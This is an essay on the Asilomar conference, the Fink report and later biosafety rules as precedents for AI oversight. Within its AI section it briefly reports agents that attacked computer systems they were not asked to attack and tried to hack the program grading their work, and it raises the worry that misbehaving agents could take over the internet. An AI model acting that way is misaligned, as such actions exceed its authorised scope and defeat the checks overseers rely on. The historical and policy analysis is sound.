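# Asilomar, the Fink report and other biology precedents in debates about AI oversight

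## The 1975 Asilomar conference and the rules it produced

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules was an international meeting of biologists in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. Its participants recommended safety rules for work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers make in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The technique was only a few years old and had not yet harmed anyone, and many of the people proposing limits on it depended on it for their careers. This is largely why the meeting is often cited in arguments about AI, where prominent researchers also warn about their own field. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that the name has become a byword for scientists reaching agreement on a hard problem. Some people cite the meeting as a model of self-regulation (rules that the people doing the work write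 for themselves), and others cite it as a warning against self-regulation. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) used it as a test case for early work on AI risk. The events that led to the meeting began with a graduate student's project.

### A shelved experiment and a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Yi's (2025) history of the project, his student Janet Mertz began working on the virus in December 1970 and planned to put some of its DNA into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm because bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might get into people and spread cancer.

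Berg was angry at first. After talking to colleagues and friends, he decided that he could not call the risk zero and had no right to accept it for the people working around him, so he stopped the experiment. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast built partly on tapes of the conference, dates the decision to December 1971, while Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) puts it in early 1972.

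One laboratory's restraint mattered less once the technique became easy. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described a simple way of inserting foreign DNA into plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes. A listener remarked that researchers could now join any DNAs they liked. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss hazards, and those present voted to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study them. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public, and *Science* published it that September.

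The Academy turned to Berg, whose small committee met for one day in April 1974. In July, eleven scientists published a second letter, asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks: adding toxin or new antibiotic-resistance genes to bacteria, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee could not agree on a much broader kind of work, splicing random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria, and asked only for care. The signatories also wanted an international conference and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

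The moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to certain experiments, was the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it, even though many scientists disliked it. Other measures supported the moratorium. Peterson records that Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments, and that one supplier of the necessary enzymes told customers in an enclosed notice not to use them for deferred work.

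### The meeting of 24–27 February 1975

Accounts put the attendance at about 140 or 150 scientists and differ on how many journalists and lawyers were there. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a total of 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, along with some experts on its hazards, and did not seek official government representatives. The people who wrote the rules were therefore mostly those who would have to follow them, which later critics called undemocratic.

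David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of two subjects, military use and the wider social questions of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer later defended this as a deliberate choice, saying that time was short and the applications in question were speculative and distant. However, one of the organisers' own working groups had warned them in writing that military applications were perhaps the greatest potential hazard, and had asked for a treaty to prohibit them.

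Much of the meeting was technical talks, and for three days nobody could foresee an agreement. Some participants thought the experiments harmless, and others wanted the halt to continue. Berg recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment separately and matching the precautions to it, which offered options between allowing everything and allowing nothing. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they and their universities could face multi-million-dollar lawsuits if someone got hurt. The organisers then drafted a provisional statement overnight.

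The organisers expected to lose a vote on the statement and had decided not to hold one. Sydney Brenner, himself an organiser, asked for one anyway, and the participants went through the document by show of hands, approving it by large majorities. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method with Boyer, voted against it. He remembered seeing only two others do so: James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter and since turned against it, and Joshua Lederberg. The list of dissenters is not certain, because the account that Grace quotes has a question mark beside Lederberg's name, and another observer saw as many as five or six hands against some points. Cohen's stated objection was to letting the organisers write up a "consensus" afterwards. This objection has some merit, since the committee redrafted the text after everyone had gone home, drawing on the votes and on later written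 comments, and the published statement is not word for word what the participants approved.

### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out two principles. Researchers should make containment, meaning the barriers that keep laboratory organisms from spreading, an essential part of an experiment's design. And the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The authors defined four levels:

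- Minimal risk: the ordinary habits of a hospital microbiology laboratory, such as wearing laboratory coats, not eating at the bench and disinfecting contaminated material promptly.
- Low risk: in addition, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, no visitors, and safety cabinets for any step likely to throw droplets into the air.
- Moderate risk: in addition, gloves, air pressure kept below that of the surroundings, and only bacteria with an impaired capacity to multiply outside the laboratory.
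- High risk: in addition, airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and weakened bacteria that researchers have rigorously tested.

An experiment's containment level was supposed to depend on its risk, but nobody could calculate that risk. Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates would be intuitive, so they made the assignments provisional. Standards would start strict, and later evidence could raise or lower an experiment's level.

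Under the 1975 Asilomar rules, researchers could copy DNA from a frog or other cold-blooded vertebrate in *E. coli* in a low-risk laboratory, provided the animal made no dangerous product and they used the safest bacteria available. Random fragments of primate DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that demonstrably grew poorly outside it, because DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was thought more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The requirements could be relaxed once researchers had worked out what a fragment contained. The conference's summary statement called for deferring experiments with toxin genes, DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

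The weakened bacteria were the newest part of the scheme. Walls and air filters can't stop an organism that someone carries out on their hands, but a bacterium that needs nutrients found only in the laboratory should die outside it. Researchers could similarly weaken the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the foreign gene, so that it would not pass into other bacteria. Berg and colleagues thought such organisms could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but wrote that researchers must test them before relying on them. The strains were still under development in February 1975, and Cohen compared the discussion to waiting for the Messiah.

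### How the recommendations became binding

The new NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended. Many biologists thought its first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than what Asilomar had recommended. Berg and others protested, 48 scientists signed a joint letter, and the committee tightened the text in December. After a public meeting and further revision, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) said the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement.

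*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the new scheme's four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three grades of biological barrier, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and EK3 meant a weakened version that had also passed tests in animals. Every permitted *E. coli* experiment needed a grade of each kind.

| DNA to copy in *E. coli* | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH Guidelines, 1976 |
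|---|---|---|
| Cold-blooded vertebrate, random fragments | Low-risk laboratory, safest available bacteria | P2 with EK2 |
| Primate, random fragments | Moderate-risk laboratory, bacteria with restricted growth | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Toxin gene | Defer | Do not attempt, if the toxin is highly potent |

By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so work on random primate fragments required a P4 laboratory, and very few of those existed.

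NIH had no legal power to regulate researchers, but it could attach conditions to its funding. The Guidelines bound its own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of their work and describe the containment, and their universities had to have a local committee to check the facilities. These committees were the forerunners of today's Institutional Biosafety Committees. Other federal agencies then adopted the same rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the Guidelines were not law but that an agency could enforce them on any researcher who took federal money. The 1974 moratorium was voluntary, but after 1976 university scientists had little choice about following the Guidelines.

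The rules still did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have covered them, but none reached the floor of either house, as Talbot recounted in 1983 in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists also lobbied against legislation.

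Companies mostly followed the rules anyway. NIH created a formal route for voluntary compliance in 1980, and by 1983, 51 firms had registered their safety committees. Some asked NIH for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit to manufacture insulin and growth hormone. Firms that wanted to sell drugs had a strong reason beyond goodwill to comply. Peterson notes that the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve recombinant DNA products only if their makers had followed the Guidelines.

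In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a review board of residents. Talbot lists a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a community worker, a physician and a professor of urban policy, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed the next month, making the rules legally binding within the city, which NIH could not do. Given time to study the question, the residents had reached a position close to that of the experts, although some scientists had feared that public involvement would end in prohibition.

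NIH soon began to loosen its rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH issued revised Guidelines in December 1978. They lowered most containment levels and exempted the least worrying experiments, but they also broadened the membership of the oversight bodies. At least six of the 25 members of the national committee had to come from fields such as law, ethics or public health, and each local committee needed two members from outside the institution. Anyone could propose further changes, and NIH then revised the Guidelines about every three months. Berg and Singer reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

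### Whether the fears were justified

The hazards feared in 1975 did not appear. Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had initially overestimated them. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done without incident and that no harm to public health from the technology had been documented. Researchers had also learned that DNA moves between species in nature, which made laboratory transfers seem much less strange.

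The precautions improved laboratory safety whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. The field had attracted biochemists with no training in handling microbes. Berg told Grace that experienced microbiologists had been horrified to see students pour gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. Under the Guidelines, these newcomers had to learn safer habits, which also protect people who work with natural pathogens.

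The second barrier, the use of weakened bacteria, worked less well. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that he and colleagues had repeated some of the original tests. The disabled strains lacked genes for making certain nutrients, so their designers assumed they would starve outside the laboratory. But when Church's group broke open ordinary *E. coli* beside them, the disabled strains survived on the contents. Ordinary *E. coli* is plentiful in guts and sewers, where an escaped strain would probably end up, so the barrier was weaker than its designers believed. This weakness caused no harm because the organisms it was meant to contain were harmless.

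All this settles whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but whether caution was reasonable in 1975 depends on what people knew then. Berg told Grace that most of his committee privately expected little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. A small chance of a very large and irreversible harm can justify a delay. There was also reason to worry about an escape, since in 1973 smallpox from a London laboratory had infected a technician, and two people died.

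Cohen came to think that the signatories of the 1974 letter had raised alarms without data. Some of the counter-arguments were available before the conference. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that gene exchange happens constantly in nature, and that new combinations with any advantage in the wild would already be common. He turned out to be broadly right. Grace found no strong evidence that disaster had been close, and no strong argument for safety that people clearly should have accepted beforehand, and left the question open.

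The caution is easier to defend given how limited the delay was. Watson recalled losing a couple of years, which mattered to people at the start of a new field, but the rules included a way to loosen them, and NIH used it. It is less clear whether the precautions would have been enough if the fears had been correct. Grace supposes that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules remove half the problem, but if a single escape could devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The Asilomar scheme of levels suited moderate hazards well, but its only real protection against the worst ones was the short list of experiments that nobody was to do.

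## Asilomar as a model and a warning for AI

Grace studied the 1975 conference because it was unclear whether preparing for risks from AI was realistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with those risks, published the study in 2015. Grace asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, what made such preparation look unpromising, then chose six handicaps and checked whether the biologists had faced them too.

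| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New organisms, but familiar remedies such as gloves and quarantine | Stranger outcomes, such as government by machines, and no obvious remedies |
| Scientific concern | Leading biologists raised the alarm, though others of equal standing disagreed | AI researchers rarely led the effort |
| Complexity | Speculative arguments that crossed several disciplines | Much the same |
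| Specificity of the solution | Mostly useless if the danger was unreal, apart from better laboratory habits | Mixed, since some of the research had other uses |
| Feedback | Nobody can recall an escaped pathogen | Mistakes might also cost too much to learn from |
| Early action | Nearly all attention went to experiments that were already possible | Preparation for events 15 or more years away |

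The cases differed most in timing. Baltimore recalled that participants gave little thought to dangers more than five years off, because they were busy with the experiments they could already do. The conference is therefore no evidence that scientists will act on a distant risk.

Two of the entries for AI are now out of date. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, joined the Center for AI Safety in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Getting democracy wrong* recounts (Blue and Hogan 2024). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks one kind of disaster could come far sooner than 15 years from now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

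Feedback has improved too. The biologists had no recombinant DNA accident to learn from, but Amodei is reacting to a real incident. A swarm of agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so developers can study the failure before a worse one happens. Grace picked the six features as reasons to expect failure, but on these three, AI safety work now looks more promising than in 2015.

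### Principles, a pause letter and safety levels

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded by technology entrepreneurs and academics, held an invitation-only conference on AI at the Asilomar conference centre. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements about research, ethics and long-term issues. Blue and Hogan report that thousands of people and organisations have signed the principles, and that the principles set the agenda for later lists of AI principles. They also find many of them vague. For example, one principle is that researchers and policymakers should have healthy exchanges, but it does not define a healthy exchange.

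The 1975 statement was much more practical than the 23 principles, which a developer can't use to decide whether a particular training run should go ahead. A biologist who wanted to copy frog DNA could look up in the statement what kind of laboratory and bacteria to use.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published an open letter that quoted the principles. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, so that they and outside experts could write safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed. The biologists had followed the reverse order, stopping first to make time for a conference. Some of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were also giving up their own experiments, while nearly all the 2023 signatories had no such work to give up, because only a few companies could train a model larger than GPT-4.

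The pause never happened. Amodei still thinks it would have made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, so the time would have been wasted. Whether researchers can use the time well is a fair test of any moratorium. The 1974 moratorium passes, because the biologists had a meeting to prepare and, after it, weakened bacteria to develop.

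By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind and supported slowing AI development, though he still opposed stopping it. In his essay, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split in the industry over the idea. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The essay calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

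Anthropic's safety policy borrowed more directly from laboratory practice. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, just as the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have ended. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic wrote that governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The first two terms would also fit the 1975 statement, which matched containment to estimated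 risk and made every assignment provisional.

Biologists' levels applied to experiments, however, so a biologist could describe an experiment beforehand and look up its level. An AI company's levels depend on what a model can do, which the company often cannot find out until it has trained and tested the model. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic split its existing thresholds for AI research into two levels, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

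Anthropic also writes and amends its own rules, whereas NIH soon took over the biologists' rules. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a substantially rewritten version 3.0, so the comparison with biosafety levels is safest for earlier versions. The company now also keeps a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal that it completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would match the combined efforts of outside testers. Such a goal is useful, but it is a weaker promise than a commitment to stop until the safeguards exist.

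Company policies can still lead to law. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Similarly, NIH turned Asilomar's recommendations into conditions of funding.

### The case for copying Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar can point to the decades of flourishing research that followed its pause and graded rules. If biologists could stop, write rules and then do more research than before, a country does not have to lose its lead because of oversight. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the history of other industries and argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI.

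After Congress reformed American drug regulation beginning in 1992, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, and approvals rose. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and attracted more investment than their peers. By contrast, the Dodd-Frank banking law raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Abiri concludes that the design of regulation matters more than its existence.

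The drug figures support this well, since the reforms gave reviewers fixed deadlines and the resources to meet them. The British figures are less convincing, because the firms that got into the scheme may have been stronger to begin with. Recombinant DNA research flourished under graded rules, but it is harder to show that the rules helped. They might have helped through public trust. Berg told Grace that by raising the alarm themselves, scientists won trust that they would not have had if someone else had raised it against them.

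People have used Asilomar to support very different policies. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) presents it as an early case of targeted rules, and recommends industry guidelines combined with limited legislation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the conference's short list of forbidden experiments as evidence that scientists will accept bans on research, and proposes far wider ones. Both descriptions of 1975 are accurate, but the second proposal goes much further beyond the precedent, since biologists gave up only a few experiments and kept the rest of their field. Grace doubted that this told us much about whether they would have halted a large part of it, especially if the danger had looked serious but the evidence had stayed weak.

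### A hazard that did not exist

In its summary of the study, MIRI calls the dangers that prompted the conference "effectively nonexistent". Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown can easily conclude that eminent scientists with no data frightened themselves and the public, and held up useful work. Watson and Cohen came to a similar view about recombinant DNA. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance raised a similar worry about AI, warning that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

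One reply is that the mistake did little harm because NIH soon loosened the rules. That argument supports temporary, adjustable rules, but not a ban that nobody has the power to lift. Another reply is that the safety of recombinant DNA is evidence only about recombinant DNA, not about AI. The biologists in 1975 were debating organisms that had never hurt anyone, while AI developers have already seen agents attack systems against the developers' wishes. Those incidents do not prove that a catastrophe is coming, but they make it hard to call the hazard imaginary.

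The absence of a hazard is also a problem for Asilomar's admirers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) offers the conference as an analogy for AI safety and says that its measures "proved effective". Scientists did comply with the measures, but the measures were never tested against a dangerous organism.

### Who chose the questions

Other critics object to how the decisions were made. Blue and Hogan draw on the science-studies scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff. Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model misunderstands democracy, because a society should decide together what it wants from a technology rather than leave the decision to the people who stand to profit alone. The organisers in 1975 kept weapons and the social uses of genetic engineering off the agenda, which reduced the matter to how to do the experiments safely. Everyone else could then only accept the experts'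 answer or react to it.

Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from the participants. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose telephone call started the affair, said he would probably have explained the danger away if the work had been his. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suggests that the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because open disagreement might have invited outsiders to take control.

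The biologists had reached a similar judgement about their own model by 2000, when the lawyer and ethicist Alexander Capron organised an anniversary meeting. Many of the original organisers came, along with philosophers, historians, lawyers and government officials. Blue and Hogan recount that the participants agreed the 1975 approach no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not settle people's commercial and ethical objections. By then, scientists also had financial interests that made self-regulation less credible.

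Later meetings therefore invited a wider range of experts, an approach that became known as "self-regulation plus". Berg helped to organise one in 2015 on editing the genes of human embryos. Including ethicists did not give the meeting any power over people who were not there, and three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos.

Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI conference repeated the faults of the 1975 meeting and added new ones. The public could read the principles afterwards but had no say in the agenda, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were absent. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, whereas many of the 2017 organisers had money at stake in AI. Blue and Hogan also object to the institute's longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. They think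 it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination.

Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda of the 1975 meeting as the reason it succeeded. They told Grace that such a conference works only for scientific questions, and a similar attempt to settle the dispute over stem cells failed because the disagreement was about values. Berg added that having so many journalists there kept the meeting from looking secretive. The case for a narrow agenda is a good defence of what the biologists did, but it limits what others can copy. A technical meeting might settle how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, but not who should own the model or how many jobs it should replace.

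Public involvement also does not have to lead to prohibition. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 reached conclusions close to the experts'. The complaint about longtermism has weakened since 2024, because the people now calling for a slowdown are mostly worried about the next few years. The laboratory risks of recombinant DNA were also speculative in 1975, although Blue and Hogan treat them as risks that biologists understood and contrast them with speculative fears about AI.

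It is still unsettled who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answers partly that slowing down gives society time to deliberate, and partly that outside evaluators and legislation should check the companies. These checks would be stronger than those the biologists accepted at Asilomar, though the initial proposal has again come from someone inside the field.

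### Why the biologists complied

The 1974 moratorium affected few researchers. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary agreement possible, and that competition and commercial pressure would make one harder to reach today. When NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, most researchers also depended on it for money. Leading AI companies answer mainly to private investors, and no single funder can set terms for all of them.

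Berg thought that commerce would end the Asilomar approach. In a 2008 article that Blue and Hogan quote, he urged publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard, AI missed its chance years ago. However, the history of recombinant DNA is more encouraging. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and needed government approval to sell their drugs. Private companies can therefore be governed if someone controls something they need.

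For AI, that thing might be computing power. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation but argues that automated research changes the problem. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but running AI scientists takes large computing resources, which authorities could monitor. The paper suggests letting researchers use the most sensitive systems only through monitored cloud services, after identity checks. This would provide some of the leverage over researchers that NIH grants provided in 1976. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that controlling computing power would not be enough on its own, because better methods can make AI more capable with the same amount of computing. Its draft therefore also restricts some research, and suggests that countries begin with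 publication and funding.

Rivalry is the harder problem. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked on American public radio whether AI leaders could follow the gene scientists' example, and described the obstacle as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists solved that problem for a few months, but the most any of them stood to lose was priority in publishing. An AI company could lose its market, and governments fear losing a military advantage. Abiri replies that such advantages do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. But a small gap can also make a pause look more dangerous to the leader, who could fall behind within months. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought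 an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

It would also be harder to define what to stop. The 1974 letter named two kinds of experiment, and any biologist could tell whether a project was one of them. A general-purpose model may help one user to design a medicine and another to break into a computer, so a rule has to cover either the model's training or its use. Anthropic has limited access. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Like Berg in 1971, Anthropic held back its own work without waiting for its rivals, but Berg stopped the experiment itself.

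## The Fink report's seven experiments and attempts to apply them to AI

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda in 1975. American biologists had to return to the subject after someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The letters added to an existing worry, since Russia's president had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept a large secret biological weapons programme despite signing the treaty against such weapons. The geneticist Gerald Fink then chaired a National Research Council committee on how to prevent the misuse of biology without stopping useful research. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report.

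The biologists at Asilomar were afraid of accidents and recommended barriers to prevent them. Barriers can't stop someone from reading a journal article and repeating the method elsewhere. The Fink committee was concerned with deliberate misuse by someone who steals a dangerous organism or uses published results to make a new one. It found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings, but no review body in any country had the job of deciding beforehand whether an experiment's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

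An Australian experiment showed how hard that decision could be. Researchers trying to control wild mice altered a mouse virus to make the animals infertile, and found that the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Some people thought that publishing the result in 2001 had helped terrorists. The committee disagreed because there had been no obvious reason to avoid the work, the methods were already in print, and the article warned other scientists of the danger.

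The committee named seven "experiments of concern", which were experiments that would:

1. make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent (better able to cause disease), or make a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen more transmissible
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect
6. help an agent to escape diagnosis or detection
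7. make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon

Experiments on the list needed review, but the committee did not want to ban all such work. Most pathogen research is meant to find out what makes pathogens dangerous, so a ban could also have weakened defences against disease.

The National Academies' Fink committee proposed adding the review to an existing system. Researchers would declare a possible experiment of concern on the form they already sent to their Institutional Biosafety Committee, the local body that reviewed recombinant DNA work. These local committees, which existed at about 400 institutions, would weigh the benefits against the dangers and pass difficult cases to the national advisory committee at NIH. Journals would screen articles voluntarily, because the Fink committee feared that vague government categories of sensitive information would drive scientists away from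 research on biological defence. A new national board of scientists and security experts would update the list and give advice.

The National Academies committee wanted this review to cover universities, government laboratories and businesses "regardless of the source of funding". It also admitted that the system would not stop a determined individual and would give little protection unless other countries adopted a similar one.

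### From review to prohibition

The government did create the board, which regrouped the seven categories in 2007. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the policies that followed the Fink report. In 2012 the government told its agencies to look for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A 2014 policy required research institutions to do the same. In 2017, after a long dispute over experiments that made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals, the government set up high-level review of work that might create a pandemic pathogen.

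The United States Government (2024) combined these policies into one, with nine outcomes of concern and a stricter tier for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. That October, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other specialists to discuss it. Participants supported its goals but found the text so ambiguous that two institutions could apply it quite differently. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect.

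The replacement, the United States Government (2026) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, came out in July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. The seven outcomes are not quite the same as the Fink report's seven categories from 2004.

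| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Closest category in the Fink report |
|---|---|
| More harmful consequences, including the creation of "mirror" organisms built from reversed molecules | Greater virulence |
| Disrupted immunity or a less effective vaccine | Ineffective vaccine |
| Resistance to prevention or treatment, or escape from detection | Drug resistance and escape from detection, as two categories |
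| Greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread | Greater transmissibility; stability came under weapons |
| Changed range of hosts or tissues | Changed range of hosts |
| Greater susceptibility of people, animals or plants | None |
| Creation or revival of an eradicated or extinct agent | None, though the report gave the synthesis of smallpox virus as an example under weapons |

Most of this regrouping dates from the board's 2007 list. The bigger change in 2026 was to what happens to a project in one of the categories. Under the Fink proposal, a committee could have approved it, but under the 2026 policy it cannot receive federal money. If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, a single independent body reviews it for the whole government. The policy also covers all biological agents, whereas the DURC policies covered only listed ones. Researchers and institutions that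 break the rules can lose their current funding and their eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years.

Critics thought the earlier policies caught too little. The US health department's panel reviewed only four projects between 2018 and 2024, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the panel had allowed almost everything it reviewed. The official record is more mixed, because the panel accepted two flu projects with changes and rejected the riskiest parts of the other two.

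More worryingly, many projects may never have reached the panel. The microbiologist Richard Ebright told the Senate that the review system "largely has existed only on paper" because NIH had failed to flag all the work that qualified, NTD reported. The government's own advisory board also found that NIH referred few projects and that its internal process was vague, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. Still, four referrals could simply mean that such experiments are rare.

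Critics of the 2026 policy think it covers too much research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". The policy allows the development of essential medical products, but a researcher can't always tell whether a basic study will lead to one.

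Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying the policy could be too loose or too strict. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspended projects on hold until the agency had its own requirements in place.

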